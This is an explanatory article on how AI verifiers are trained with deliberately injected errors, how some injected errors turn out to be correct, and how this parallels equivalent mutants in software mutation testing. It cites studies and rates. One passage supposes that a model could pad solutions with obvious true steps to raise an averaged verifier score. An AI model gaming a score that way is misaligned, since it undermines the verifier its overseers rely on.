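# Synthetic errors that are actually correct, and their effect on training AI verifiers

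## How AI verifiers are trained on manufactured errors

A verifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether a piece of work, or one step of it, is correct. The work is usually a solution to a mathematics problem or a computer program, written by another model. To train a verifier, developers need examples of correct work and examples of incorrect work, which they call negatives. Good negatives are scarce, so developers often create them by having a person or a model change something in correct work and label the result incorrect. This deliberate change is called an injected error. Sometimes the change alters only the wording, and work that is still correct enters the training data labelled as incorrect. Such an example is called a mislabelled negative.

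Software testers ran into the same problem in the 1970s. They too make small deliberate changes to programs, and some of the changed programs behave exactly like the originals. Testers call these equivalent mutants.

### Outcome verifiers, process reward models and critics

The simplest verifier learns only from whether a solution's final answer is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) calls it an outcome-supervised reward model ("reward model" because its score can serve as a reward when training another model). Its labels are easy to produce, since a script can compare the final answer with the answer key. They are also somewhat unreliable, because a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is still labeled correct.

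A process reward model (PRM) scores every step instead. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a solution of k steps and returns k numbers between 0 and 1. To get one score for the whole solution, Zeng and colleagues consider using the lowest step score, the last one or the average. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities together, which gives the probability that every step is right. With the lowest score or the product, one low step score gives the whole solution a low score. That is appropriate if the step is bad, but if it is sound, the verifier has made a false rejection (it marked correct work as wrong), and a correct solution gets a low score because of it. The opposite mistake, passing wrong work as correct, is a false acceptance.

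Scoring steps seems to help verifiers pick correct solutions. Lightman and colleagues took recent school and competition exam questions, sampled 100 solutions to each, and used different methods to choose one. The PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote.

A critic also explains in words what is wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI. CriticGPT reads a question and a code answer, quotes the suspicious lines, and comments on each.

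A second, independent distinction is between discriminative verifiers, which output only a number, and generative verifiers, which write out their checking and then give a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a generative PRM on about 8,000 step labels, and it beat discriminative PRMs trained on roughly a hundred times as much data. So generative verifiers need fewer labels, but they still need good ones. Khalifa and colleagues kept only the written checks whose verdicts matched human step labels.

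### What verifiers are for

The oldest of these uses is picking the best of several answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write many candidate solutions to each grade-school problem and kept the one their verifier ranked highest, a method now called best-of-N. A common variant adds up the verifier's scores for all the candidates that reach the same final answer, then picks the answer with the highest total.

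A PRM can also score a solution before it is finished. In beam search, a model proposes several first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the highest-scoring few. The model then proposes several continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. A false rejection is easy to miss here because the search drops a sound line of reasoning before it reaches an answer.

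*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and a verifier whose scores serve as that model's reward. This reward discourages the proof-writing model from producing whatever the verifier consistently marks down, including correct work.

Some pipelines make the verifier strict on purpose. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark suite for advanced proofs, the verifier checks each proof eight times and the pipeline accepts the proof only if all eight passes do. The reasoning is that errors in hard proofs are subtle and a single pass may miss them. The price is that one false rejection out of eight is enough to throw out a good proof. Suppose each pass wrongly rejected a correct proof 5% of the time, independently of the others. Then the pipeline would reject 1 − 0.95⁸ of correct proofs, or about a third. (Real passes of the same model are surely not independent, so take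 this as an illustration of the direction and not as an estimate.)

Finally, verifiers help human reviewers. In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reviewers preferred critiques from a person working with CriticGPT to those from an unaided person more than 60% of the time. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that by late 2025 a code review model was reading every internal pull request (a proposed change to the code) at OpenAI, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive.

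### Why not just collect real mistakes?

AI verifiers are trained on manufactured errors mostly because human labelling costs too much. The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues built from model-written solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. Labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels over 101,599 solutions, of which about 800,000 labels over 75,000 solutions were fit for training. Before the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a 30-question screening test. Even so, Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the dataset's accuracy at only around 80%. Reviewing code is expensive too, as contractors in the CriticGPT project took a median of around fifty minutes to write a single critique.

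Real mistakes are also unevenly spread. In the first phase of PRM800K, 85.1% of the solutions ended correctly, so labellers spent much of their time confirming correct work. Lightman and colleagues then switched to showing them mainly convincing solutions with wrong final answers, and the share that ended correctly fell to 13.2%. Even in this second phase, where most solutions failed, 74.1% of the individual steps were correct.

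The first error in a natural wrong answer can be hard to find. Such answers may contain several errors that interact, so it isn't obvious which step is at fault (*StructReward*, 2026). *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) tested how well models find the first invalid step, using 100 synthetic logic solutions of seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1 classified steps as valid or invalid with 94.1% accuracy but identified the first invalid one in only 82.5% of solutions. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. Injecting an error removes the need to search, because whoever made the edit knows where it is.

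Steps can instead be labelled automatically, using rollouts. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that these labels correlate poorly with human ones, regardless of the number of rollouts or the model's capability. A strong model may recover from a bad step, which makes that step look good. It may also make a mistake after a sound step, which makes the sound step look bad, so rollouts also produce mislabelled negatives.

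McAleese and colleagues had another reason for planting bugs, specific to critics. If nobody knows what is wrong with a program, the people rating critiques of it can't easily tell a good critique from a confident bad one. With a planted bug, they can check whether the critique caught it. Critics trained on unmodified code performed worse. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that planted bugs don't follow the natural distribution of model errors. The planted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones, and more severe on average.

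### Making an error to order

The usual pipeline is short. Take correct work, change one step, label the result wrong, train.

Zeng and colleagues give a clear example of the second stage. They started with solutions that an automatic labeller had passed as fully correct, and gave each one to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt asked the model to choose a step where the reasoning could naturally go astray and to write an incorrect replacement in the same style. It offered two error types, drawn at random from a list of five: contradicting an earlier step, bringing in something irrelevant, stating a false fact, making a false assumption, or misreading the question. The model also had to explain why its new step was wrong. This produced 73,829 incorrect steps. (Adding them to the training data did not significantly improve the verifier overall.)

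Other developers produce the errors differently. *StructReward* has a strong model rewrite exactly one step and leave the others unchanged. Chi and Wang work with symbolic logic, where a program can recompute everything after the edit as if the corrupted step were true, so the later steps are consistent with the error. In the CriticGPT project, people made the edits by hand. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) instead trains a second model to corrupt steps, rewarding it when the PRM misses the error. Half of the PRM's training data is correct steps and the other half is the second model's output.

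The weak point is the label. In the basic pipeline, it records what the editor was supposed to do, and nobody checks that the edited step is wrong. Zeng and colleagues describe no separate check that the model had introduced an error, beyond the model's own explanation. *StructReward* checks that exactly one step changed materially and that the response still parses, but a step can pass both checks and still be correct. Chi and Wang are stricter. For most error types, they use a program to test whether the new step still follows from the earlier ones, and they discard the example if it does. The contamination rate of a dataset is the share of its negatives that are mislabelled.

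### The older practice: mutation testing

Programmers were deliberately creating errors long before anyone trained a verifier. *Mutation 2000*, by Offutt and Untch, traces the idea to 1971, when Richard Lipton proposed it in a class term paper. The first major publications appeared at the end of the 1970s.

Mutation testing checks how good a program's tests are. When a program passes its test suite (a set of inputs with known correct outputs), the program may be correct, or the tests may be too weak to catch its errors. To find out, a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. The rule that produces the change is called a mutation operator. For example, one operator swaps a comparison for another, and another deletes a statement. Mothra, a widely known tool from 1987, had 22 operators for Fortran.

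The tool then runs the tests on every mutant. If any test gives a different result from the original program, the tests have killed the mutant. Otherwise, the mutant survives. A killed mutant shows that the tests would have caught that mistake if a programmer had made it. The mutation score is the share of killable mutants that the tests kill.

*An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* traces the argument for using tiny changes in place of real bugs to two assumptions from 1978. The first is that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, so their faults tend to be small. The second is that tests that catch the small faults will also catch most of the complicated ones. One experiment gives the second assumption some support. Tests that caught all the single-change mutants of a few small programs also caught over 99% of mutants with two or three changes.

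A mutant may survive because the tests are too weak and need another case, or because it does exactly what the original program does on every input. The second kind is called an equivalent mutant, and no test can kill it. No program can detect all equivalent mutants (the general problem is undecidable), so in the traditional process a person reads the survivors and marks the equivalent ones by hand. Offutt and Untch call this work "very tedious and error-prone".

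### Two edits that change nothing

Here is a function that returns the larger of two integers:

```
def larger(a, b):
    return a if a > b else b
```

A mutation operator changes the strict comparison `>` into the non-strict `>=`. The two versions can take different paths only when a and b are equal. The original then returns b and the mutant returns a, but these are the same number. Compare a mutant that has `<` in the same place:

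| Input (a, b) | Original, `>` | Mutant, `>=` | Mutant, `<` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The `<` mutant returns the smaller number, and either of the first two inputs kills it. The `>=` mutant is equivalent. The University of Washington course slides *Mutation-based Testing* illustrate the same idea with a function that returns the smaller number rather than the larger.

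The second example is a mathematics problem, which is to count the positive integers whose squares are below 10. In a correct solution, 3² is 9 and 4² is 16, so "n is at most 3", and the answer is three (1, 2 and 3). A model asked to inject an error changes "n is at most 3" to "n is less than 4". The two statements are equivalent for integers, so the step is still correct, although the changed comparison and number make it look like an off-by-one error. A real error would be "n is at most 4", which wrongly includes 4, whose square is 16.

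In mutation testing, the `>=` mutant survives every test, and eventually a person looks at it and sees why. Verifier training includes no such review. The "less than 4" step gets the label "incorrect" as soon as the model writes it. If the verifier then correctly accepts the step, training counts that as a false acceptance and adjusts the verifier to be less likely to accept such a step next time.

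A verifier may be trained on two solutions that are identical except that one says "n is at most 3" and is labelled "correct", while the other says "n is less than 4" and is labelled "incorrect". For an integer n, the two statements are equivalent, so whatever the verifier learns from the pair must come from something other than the mathematics. It might learn to distrust a particular phrasing, or any unusual phrasing. It might learn little if enough correctly labelled examples outweigh the bad one. Mislabelled negatives raise the questions of which of these outcomes occurs, how many such pairs it takes, and what happens to the models that the verifier later judges.

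## What it means for a changed program or reasoning step to be still correct

Researchers settled the definition of "still correct" for programs decades ago and proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a changed program meets it. There is no settled definition for reasoning steps. People who build and test verifiers use several, and a step that is correct under one can be an error under another.

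### When two programs are equivalent

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output on every allowed input. A program that runs forever on some input gives no output there, so it is not equivalent to one that finishes on that input.

Whether a change preserves correctness can depend on the set of allowed inputs. In the function `larger`, replacing `>` with `>=` makes no difference for integers. But Python also accepts a call such as `larger(1, 1.0)`, for which the original returns 1.0 and the mutant returns 1. These are equal but print differently, so a test that compares printed output kills the mutant. Similarly, the reasoning steps "n is at most 3" and "n is less than 4" are equivalent for integers, but 3.5 satisfies only the second.

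Whether a mutant is equivalent also depends on what counts as output. The blog post *Equivalent, Redundant, Trivial and Stubborn Mutants* (2016) includes runtime requirements among the things equivalent programs must share. By that standard, a mutant that gives the right answers a thousand times more slowly may not be equivalent.

Whether a mutant is equivalent depends only on the original and mutated programs, not on any tests. According to the blog post, some publications get this wrong. The looser usage still appears in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser, 2024), which at one point describes equivalent mutants as giving the same output "when subjected to a set of tests", although it also says, correctly, that no test can kill one. Taken literally, the looser wording would make nearly every mutant equivalent under a bad enough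 test suite.

### Why no algorithm can decide equivalence

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Machiry's lecture notes, *Undecidability of Program Properties*, give the argument. Suppose a program H could always decide it. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on its own code. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no.

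If D stops when run on its own code, H's answer must have been no. If it loops forever, H's answer must have been yes. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

To get from halting to equivalence, take any program M and any input x, and write two more programs. In Python, Machiry's pair looks like this:

```
def main1(a):
    return 1

def main2(a):
    M(x)
    return 1
```

Suppose `main1` always returns 1, and `main2` runs a program M on an input x, ignores the result, and then returns 1. The two programs are equivalent exactly when M halts on x, because otherwise `main2` never returns. An algorithm that decided equivalence for every pair of programs would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

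Checking whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program is, in general, no easier than checking an arbitrary pair of programs, even though a mutant differs from the original by only one small change. `main1` is `main2` with one statement deleted, and deleting a statement is a standard mutation operator.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues made the same point in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980) with decision tables, which list the conditions under which a program takes each action. Suppose a rule applies whenever condition 1 holds, regardless of condition 2, and a mutant requires both. The mutant is equivalent to the original exactly when condition 1 always implies condition 2, and one can choose the conditions so that no algorithm can determine whether it does.

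They also concluded that where equivalence is undecidable, no automatic method can produce, for every program, a set of tests that kills every non-equivalent program in a given class of alternatives. If such a method existed, anyone could decide whether an alternative in that class was equivalent by running the tests on it, because only an equivalent program would pass them all.

In 1982, Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin took this further by asking what it means for tests to demonstrate that a program is correct. *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (Bergadano and Gunetti, 1996) explains the two answers they considered. In the first, the tests must expose any difference between the program and a correct version. The second suits the more common situation in which nobody has a correct version, but a known set of candidates should include one. The tests then only need to distinguish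 the program from the other candidates. Budd and Angluin related both ideas to the problem of deciding whether two programs are equivalent.

Many pairs are still easy to judge, since undecidability means only that no single algorithm gets every pair right. Budd and colleagues found a class of programs for which a single test is enough. These programs only take lists apart and put the pieces together, with no conditions, loops or wasted work. If two of them agree on one input whose elements are all different, they agree on every input for which both are defined.

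### Why a difference is easier to prove than equivalence

A single input on which two programs give different outputs proves that they are not equivalent, and anyone can check it by running both. Proving that they are equivalent takes an argument that covers every input, and there may be infinitely many. Matching outputs on a million tests are not a proof, because the programs could still differ on an input that wasn't tested.

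(There is an awkward exception. If a mutant differs from the original only by running forever on some input, no finite run can prove it, because a program that has run for an hour may still be about to finish. Testing tools usually set a time limit and treat a mutant that exceeds it as killed.)

Straubinger and colleagues studied Code Defenders, a teaching game in which this asymmetry arises. Some players write mutants and others write tests to kill them. A player who suspects that a mutant is equivalent can challenge its author to an "equivalence duel". The author wins by submitting a test that kills the mutant, which proves that it was not equivalent. If the author submits a test that fails to kill it, or gives in, the game treats the mutant as equivalent. This does not prove equivalence, since the author may have missed an input that would kill the mutant.

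Straubinger and colleagues ran the tests from five years of games against 18,223 mutants. The tests killed 16,595 of them, which showed that those mutants were not equivalent to the original program. The other 1,628 could have been equivalent or just poorly tested, and more analysis was needed to tell which.

Bergadano and Gunetti's system searches for inputs on which a program and each of its alternatives give different outputs. When it finds one, it adds that input to the tests. When it finds none within a time limit, it treats the alternative as equivalent and drops it, so it can drop a program that differs only on some rare input.

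A counterexample shows that an injected error in a mathematical solution really is an error, just as a killing test does for a changed program. Suppose an edit to the solution of the problem about squares below 10 changes "n is at most 3" to "n is less than 3". The number 3 is a counterexample to the new step, because 3² is 9, which is below 10. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that a step is correct.

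### Equivalent to the original, or correct?

A mutant is equivalent if it behaves the same as the original program, and correct if it meets the specification, which states what the program is supposed to do. A mutant can have one property without the other.

A function that searches a list for a value might have the specification "return a position where the value occurs". The original searches from the left, and a mutant searches from the right. For the value 5 in the list 5, 7, 5, the original returns position 0 and the mutant returns position 2. The programs are not equivalent, and the mutant fails a test that expects 0, but both answers meet the specification. If a training pipeline labels the mutant incorrect because it failed the test, the mutant becomes a mislabelled negative.

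If the original is correct, every equivalent mutant is correct too, but a mutant that isn't equivalent may also be correct. Removing all equivalent mutants from a training set would still leave mislabelled negatives wherever a task allows more than one right answer.

The original program may also be wrong. An equivalent mutant then has the same bug, and the label "incorrect" is accurate by accident. A mutation could even fix the bug. Budd and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a competent programmer's program either computes the intended function or is close to a program that does. In the second case, one of the small changes might be the repair.

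The distinction between the two comparisons also applies to tests. Bergadano and Gunetti describe a version that Elaine Weyuker proposed in 1983, based on inferring a program from its test inputs and outputs. If the inferred program is equivalent to the one under test, the tests are "program adequate". Such tests capture exactly what the program does, but they may not show that it is correct. If the inferred program is equivalent to the specification, the tests are "specification adequate".

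### Stubborn and duplicate mutants

A stubborn mutant is one that tests can detect but rarely do. *Equivalent, Redundant, Trivial and Stubborn Mutants* calls a mutant x% stubborn if at most x% of the test inputs detect it. Suppose a program checks `age >= 18` and a mutant checks `age > 18`. If the test inputs are the whole-number ages from 0 to 99, only the input 18 detects the mutant, so it is 1% stubborn. A tester who tried 30 of these ages, but not 18, would see no difference between this mutant and an equivalent one, even though "incorrect" is the right label for it because it contains a real error.

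Some researchers count only the inputs that reach the changed line, so that a mutant isn't called stubborn just because it sits in code that seldom runs. If one test in a hundred reaches the line and that test kills the mutant, the mutant was easy to detect once reached.

Testers often want stubborn mutants, because mutants that almost any test kills reveal little about a test suite. In *Domain-RIP Analysis*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2019) propose measuring how hard each mutant is to kill and choosing the hard ones. But difficulty has to be measured among mutants that can be killed at all, so testers still have to identify the equivalent mutants, which no test can kill. In *A study of equivalent and stubborn mutation operators*, Yao, Harman and Jia (2014) relied on human analysis to do this.

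Duplicate mutants are equivalent to each other but not to the original. In `larger`, changing `>` to either `<` or `<=` gives a function that returns the smaller integer. Any test that kills one mutant also kills the other. Papadakis, Jia and colleagues (2015), in *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, point out that a tester can discard either one. Duplicates in a verifier's training data may be wasteful because they repeat the same mistake in different wording, but their labels are correct.

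### Five ways for a step to be correct

A changed program's outputs can be compared with the original's, but a reasoning step doesn't have outputs in the same way. Comparing final answers is a weaker check because a solution usually deals with a single problem, so getting the same answer after an edit is more like passing one test than proving equivalence. An edited step can also differ from the original and still be correct, since most problems can be solved in many ways and the new step may belong to a different valid solution.

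So what should a step be judged on? There are at least five properties that people might have in mind:

- **Truth.** What the step states is true of the problem.
- **Support.** The statement follows from the problem and the earlier steps.
- **Valid justification.** The reason or rule given for the statement actually establishes it.
- **Usefulness.** The step helps to solve the problem.
- **Answer survival.** The solution still reaches the right final answer.

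Once a solution contains an error, a later step can follow from the earlier ones and still be false. Suppose the task is to compute 7 × 8 + 4, which is 60, and the solver writes "7 × 8 = 54" and then "so the total is 58". The second step correctly adds 4 to 54, but the total is wrong. A verifier meant to find the first error should probably accept the second step, while a verifier meant to flag every false statement should flag it.

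Support is also hard to define precisely. The correct answer to a well-posed math exercise follows from the problem statement, so a "solution" that gives only the answer would pass a test that checks only for derivability. A teacher who objects that a step doesn't follow often means that the reader can't see how it follows, and how large a gap is acceptable depends on the reader.

A few hard cases show how much depends on the choice of property.

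A reasoning step can reach a true conclusion through an invalid rule. Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The conclusion is true and derivable, and the final answer is correct, but the justification is invalid. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 would also give 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. Chi and Wang have to handle such cases even in symbolic logic. They call a step valid if its conclusion can be derived from what came before, but for errors such as using a rule in the wrong direction, they check the step's structure instead, because the statements involved may still be true.

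While counting the positive integers whose squares are below 10, a solver adds the redundant step that 2 is even. This step is true and does no harm, but it doesn't help solve the problem.

If a solver goes from a complicated expression straight to its correct value without showing any working, the step contains no invalid justification. Whether the omission is an error depends on how much working the task requires. A grader of proofs would probably object to it, but it wouldn't matter on a multiple-choice exam.

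Two errors can cancel out. For example, a solver computing 7 × 8 + 4 might write "7 × 8 = 54" and then "54 + 4 = 60". Both equations are false, but the final answer is right, so anyone who judges the steps by the final answer will accept both.

**A wrong step that the solver repairs.** This time the solver follows "7 × 8 = 54" with "wait, 7 × 8 is 56, so the total is 60". The first step is still false. The repair is correct but contradicts it, so a verifier that only looks for contradictions could mark the repair as the error.

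| Step | True | Supported | Justification valid | Useful | Answer survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64 = 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "2 is even" | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Leap to the correct value | yes | yes, but not visibly | none given | yes | yes |
| "7 × 8 = 54", later cancelled or repaired | no | no | no | no | yes |
| "54 + 4 = 60" | no | no | no | by luck | yes |
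| "7 × 8 is 56, so the total is 60" | yes | yes, from the problem | yes | yes | yes |

The last column is "yes" in every row, so answer survival is a poor guide to whether a step is correct. Rollout labels, which are based on final answers, come closest to measuring this property and have the same weakness.

Truth alone is not enough either, because the crossed-out sixes would pass. A verifier meant to judge reasoning should at least require that a step is true, that it follows from what came before, and that any reason it gives is valid. Whether the step is useful is a separate judgement, and it causes most of the disagreement in practice.

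### What counts as an error in PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built PRMBench, a benchmark for testing process reward models, by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of error. It has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, in nine categories. The last column of the table below matches each category to the property that its definition seems to target.

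| PRMBench category | What the solution contains | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | steps that could be removed without affecting correctness | usefulness |
| Non-circular logic | reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | usefulness, sometimes justification |
| Empirical soundness | a statement that contradicts established facts | truth |
| Step consistency | two steps that contradict each other | truth of at least one step |
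| Domain consistency | a rule that is valid elsewhere but not in this problem | justification |
| Confidence invariance | a false statement made with great confidence | truth |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | a missing condition or assumption | support |
| Deception resistance | a statement altered subtly to make it inaccurate | truth |
| Multi-solution consistency | a different, fully correct solution | none |

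Most of these are clearly errors, but redundancy is an exception. Song and colleagues write that redundant steps "do not affect correctness", and include them because they add computation and make solutions harder to follow. Yet they tell the people checking the data that the modified solution must be "exactly wrong" and fit its error type. A solution whose only fault is an unnecessary true statement does not seem to meet both requirements.

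Their own worked example shows how far the labels can drift from truth, and it isn't even from the redundancy category. The problem is to compute

(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8).

The solution correctly reduces this to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8), then turns to the formula for the sum of two sines, which doesn't help with a product. From that point on, steps 8 to 15 are all labeled wrong.

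Checked one at a time, some of these steps are correct and others are not. The plan in step 8, to use the formula, is a bad one. Step 9 states the formula correctly, and steps 10 and 11 apply it without a mistake. Step 12 gets the angles wrong and so gives the sum as √2 instead of about 1.31, and step 13 repeats that value. The remark in step 14 that none of this helps to compute the product is true. Step 15 gives the correct product, 1/8, but shows no working.

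Only two of the eight steps contain a false equation. Song and colleagues attribute the right answer to "fortunate errors", but the solution never uses the √2 to reach 1/8. Labelling step 9 "wrong" makes sense if the label means that the solver has gone off track, but the formula itself is correct.

### Other labels draw the line elsewhere

Zeng and colleagues used a different standard when they had a language model label solutions for VersaPRM. Their prompt has the model grade each step as good, OK or bad. A correct but redundant step gets an OK, so it doesn't count as an error. But even a correct step is bad if it is off-topic, leads to a dead end or into circular reasoning, or is hard to verify because it is poorly explained.

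| A correct step that is... | Song and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| redundant | error | OK |
| circular | error | bad |
| off-topic | error, if treated as redundant | bad |
| hard to verify | no separate category | bad |

The grades sometimes overlap. The prompt grades a logical approach as "good" even if it ultimately goes in the wrong direction, but it lists steps that lead to dead ends as "bad", so a sensible attempt that fails seems to qualify for both. The difference between a redundant remark ("OK") and an irrelevant one ("bad") is also small, and "2 is even" could receive either grade.

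According to the prompt, a good step can correct an earlier mistake. But Zeng and colleagues discard everything after the first bad step in each solution, so if the labeller catches the mistake, they leave the later repair out of the training data.

The same ambiguity affects the errors that Zeng and colleagues injected. One of their five error types is a step that adds information irrelevant to the question. The model making the edit was also told to cause a deviation that "significantly harms the correctness" of the reasoning. A true but irrelevant sentence fits the error type but does not follow the instruction, so it is a mislabelled negative only if the label means that the step harms correctness.

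PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, has a third label, "neutral", between correct and incorrect. According to Song and colleagues, neutral steps are often redundant. So a redundant step could be neutral in PRM800K, OK under Zeng and colleagues' prompt, and an error in PRMBench.

### Is a redundant step labelled wrong mislabelled?

One argument for counting a redundant step as correct is that it is true, it follows from the earlier steps, and removing it would leave a correct solution. Labeling it incorrect can also affect how whole solutions are rated. If a verifier learns to give redundant steps low scores, and its users rate a solution by its lowest step score, a single redundant step can give a correct solution a low rating.

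Counting redundant steps as errors may also discourage checking. When a solver substitutes its answer back into the original equation, that step is redundant under PRMBench's definition if the answer was right, because deleting it would change nothing. But the same kind of check can catch a wrong answer, and the solver can't know in advance which checks will be unnecessary.

On the other side, a label means whatever the people who made the dataset say it means. Song and colleagues define redundancy openly and give reasons for penalising it. A verifier that guides a search needs some way to prefer steps that make progress, or the search may waste its time on true statements that lead nowhere. Padding could also be a way to game the score. If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, a model can raise it by adding obvious truths. (This doesn't work if the score is the lowest step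 score or the product of them all.)

The case for a negative label is sometimes stronger for circular reasoning. PRMBench defines this as reasoning that loops back to a previous step, which covers both repeating an earlier result and assuming the conclusion in order to prove it. Repeating a result is only redundant, but assuming the conclusion is an error even if every statement in the loop is true, because the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

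The behaviour of existing verifiers suggests that many learned a narrower idea of error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the strongest open PRMs that Song and colleagues tested, flagged 38.7% of all the steps labelled wrong in PRMBench, but only 5.4% of those in the redundancy category. Song and colleagues see this as a weakness in PRMs, but it could equally be the result of testing a model that learned to judge correctness on correct steps labelled as errors. GPT-4o flagged 70.4% of the steps labelled wrong in the redundancy category, but it also rejected about a third of the steps labelled correct there.

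The argument is stronger for counting a valid but redundant step as correct when the label is simply "incorrect" and people will use the verifier's score to judge correctness. The objections are good reasons to measure redundancy, but not to call it incorrectness. Redundancy can be scored separately from validity, as Song and colleagues' evaluation procedure already does.

Until datasets separate mathematically false steps from redundant or circular ones, their contamination rates will depend partly on how "error" is defined. In PRMBench, 1,516 of the 6,216 problems belong to the redundancy and circularity categories. Two people could agree about the mathematics of every step in those solutions and still disagree about how many of the negatives are mislabelled.

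## How often manufactured errors turn out to be correct

In recent studies of mutated programs, about 1% to 13% of the deliberate changes left the program equivalent to the original. Older work reports rates of up to 39%. There is much less evidence about reasoning steps, and it gives only a loose upper limit on the rate.

### Three measures that are easy to confuse

The equivalence rate is the share of mutants that behave exactly like the original, usually as judged by a person who has studied the code. The survival rate is the share that pass every test, including mutants with real bugs that the tests miss. The rejection rate is the share of edits that a data pipeline discards for failing some behavioural check, typically because they broke no test. Only the equivalence rate measures how often a manufactured error is correct, and the other two can be many times higher.

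*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes results for a batch of mutants that GPT-4o wrote for a set of Java programs. The existing tests killed 74% of the mutants, so 26% survived. The researchers checked 95 survivors by hand and found that 11 were equivalent, or 12%, which implies that roughly 3% of the whole batch was equivalent (12% of 26%). In a separate sample from the whole batch, 3 of 96 mutants were equivalent, which is also about 3%. The batch's equivalence rate is therefore much lower than both its survival rate and the equivalence rate among survivors.

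The share of surviving mutants that are equivalent depends on the tests as well as the mutants. Better tests kill more of the mutants with real bugs but none of the equivalent ones, so this share rises as the tests improve.

### Mutants made by tools

The usual published range for equivalent mutants is 4% to 39% of all mutants, a figure that *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeats from earlier work. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical rate for rule-based tools at 10% to 15%.

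Wang and colleagues found lower rates for two widely used Java tools: 1 equivalent mutant in a sample of 97 for PIT, and 2 in 96 for Major. These samples are small, and the PIT result is just about compatible with a true rate of 5%. But modern tools may really do better, since some, including PIT, have mechanisms to avoid or identify equivalent mutants.

The rate depends heavily on the mutation operator. One traditional operator replaces a number with its absolute value, which changes nothing if the number can never be negative. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign is much more likely to change the result, which stays the same only when the second number is zero.

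How often a manufactured error turns out to be correct also depends on the programming language. JavaScript ignores extra arguments in a function call, so adding one often has no effect, but in Java the same edit would normally fail to compile. Prolog has a command called the cut, which stops the program from looking for alternative solutions. Adding or removing a cut makes no difference when there are no alternatives to find.

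*What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) describes a tool that made 16,000 buggy programs from correct solutions to student exercises, aiming to match the mix of mistakes that students make. The tool discards any edit that leaves the test results unchanged. It discarded edits to cuts so often that they made up only 1.3% of the synthetic bugs, well below their share of real ones. Some of the discarded edits may still have been real bugs that the available tests missed.

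The rate also varies from one program to another. In the Code Defenders study, it was more than six times as high for one Java class as for another, although the players were all students following much the same rules.

### Mutants made by people

Straubinger and colleagues studied games of Code Defenders that students at the University of Passau played in software testing courses from 2018 to 2022. The games used ten Java classes, two of which were versions of the same class. A total of 1,628 mutants (8.9%) survived all 11,261 of the students' tests.

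An automatic comparison of compiled code identified 434 of the surviving mutants as equivalent. The researchers judged 268 of the others by hand and extrapolated to the rest. They estimate that 5.75% of all the mutants, or roughly 1,050, were equivalent.

| Java class | Mutants | Survived | Equivalent (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteVector | 608 | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| HSLColor | 739 | 25.2% | 13.0% |
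| Rational | 1,383 | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Lift | 1,862 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| SparseIntArray | 3,702 | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Document | 1,791 | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Complex, version 2 | 1,374 | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Complex, version 1 | 1,447 | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| IntHashMap | 3,472 | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Options | 1,845 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| **All** | **18,223** | **8.9%** | **5.75%** |

Almost two thirds of the survivors were equivalent, compared with 12% in the GPT-4o batch. The tests probably explain most of this gap. Students had spent years trying to kill these mutants, so relatively few real bugs were left among the survivors.

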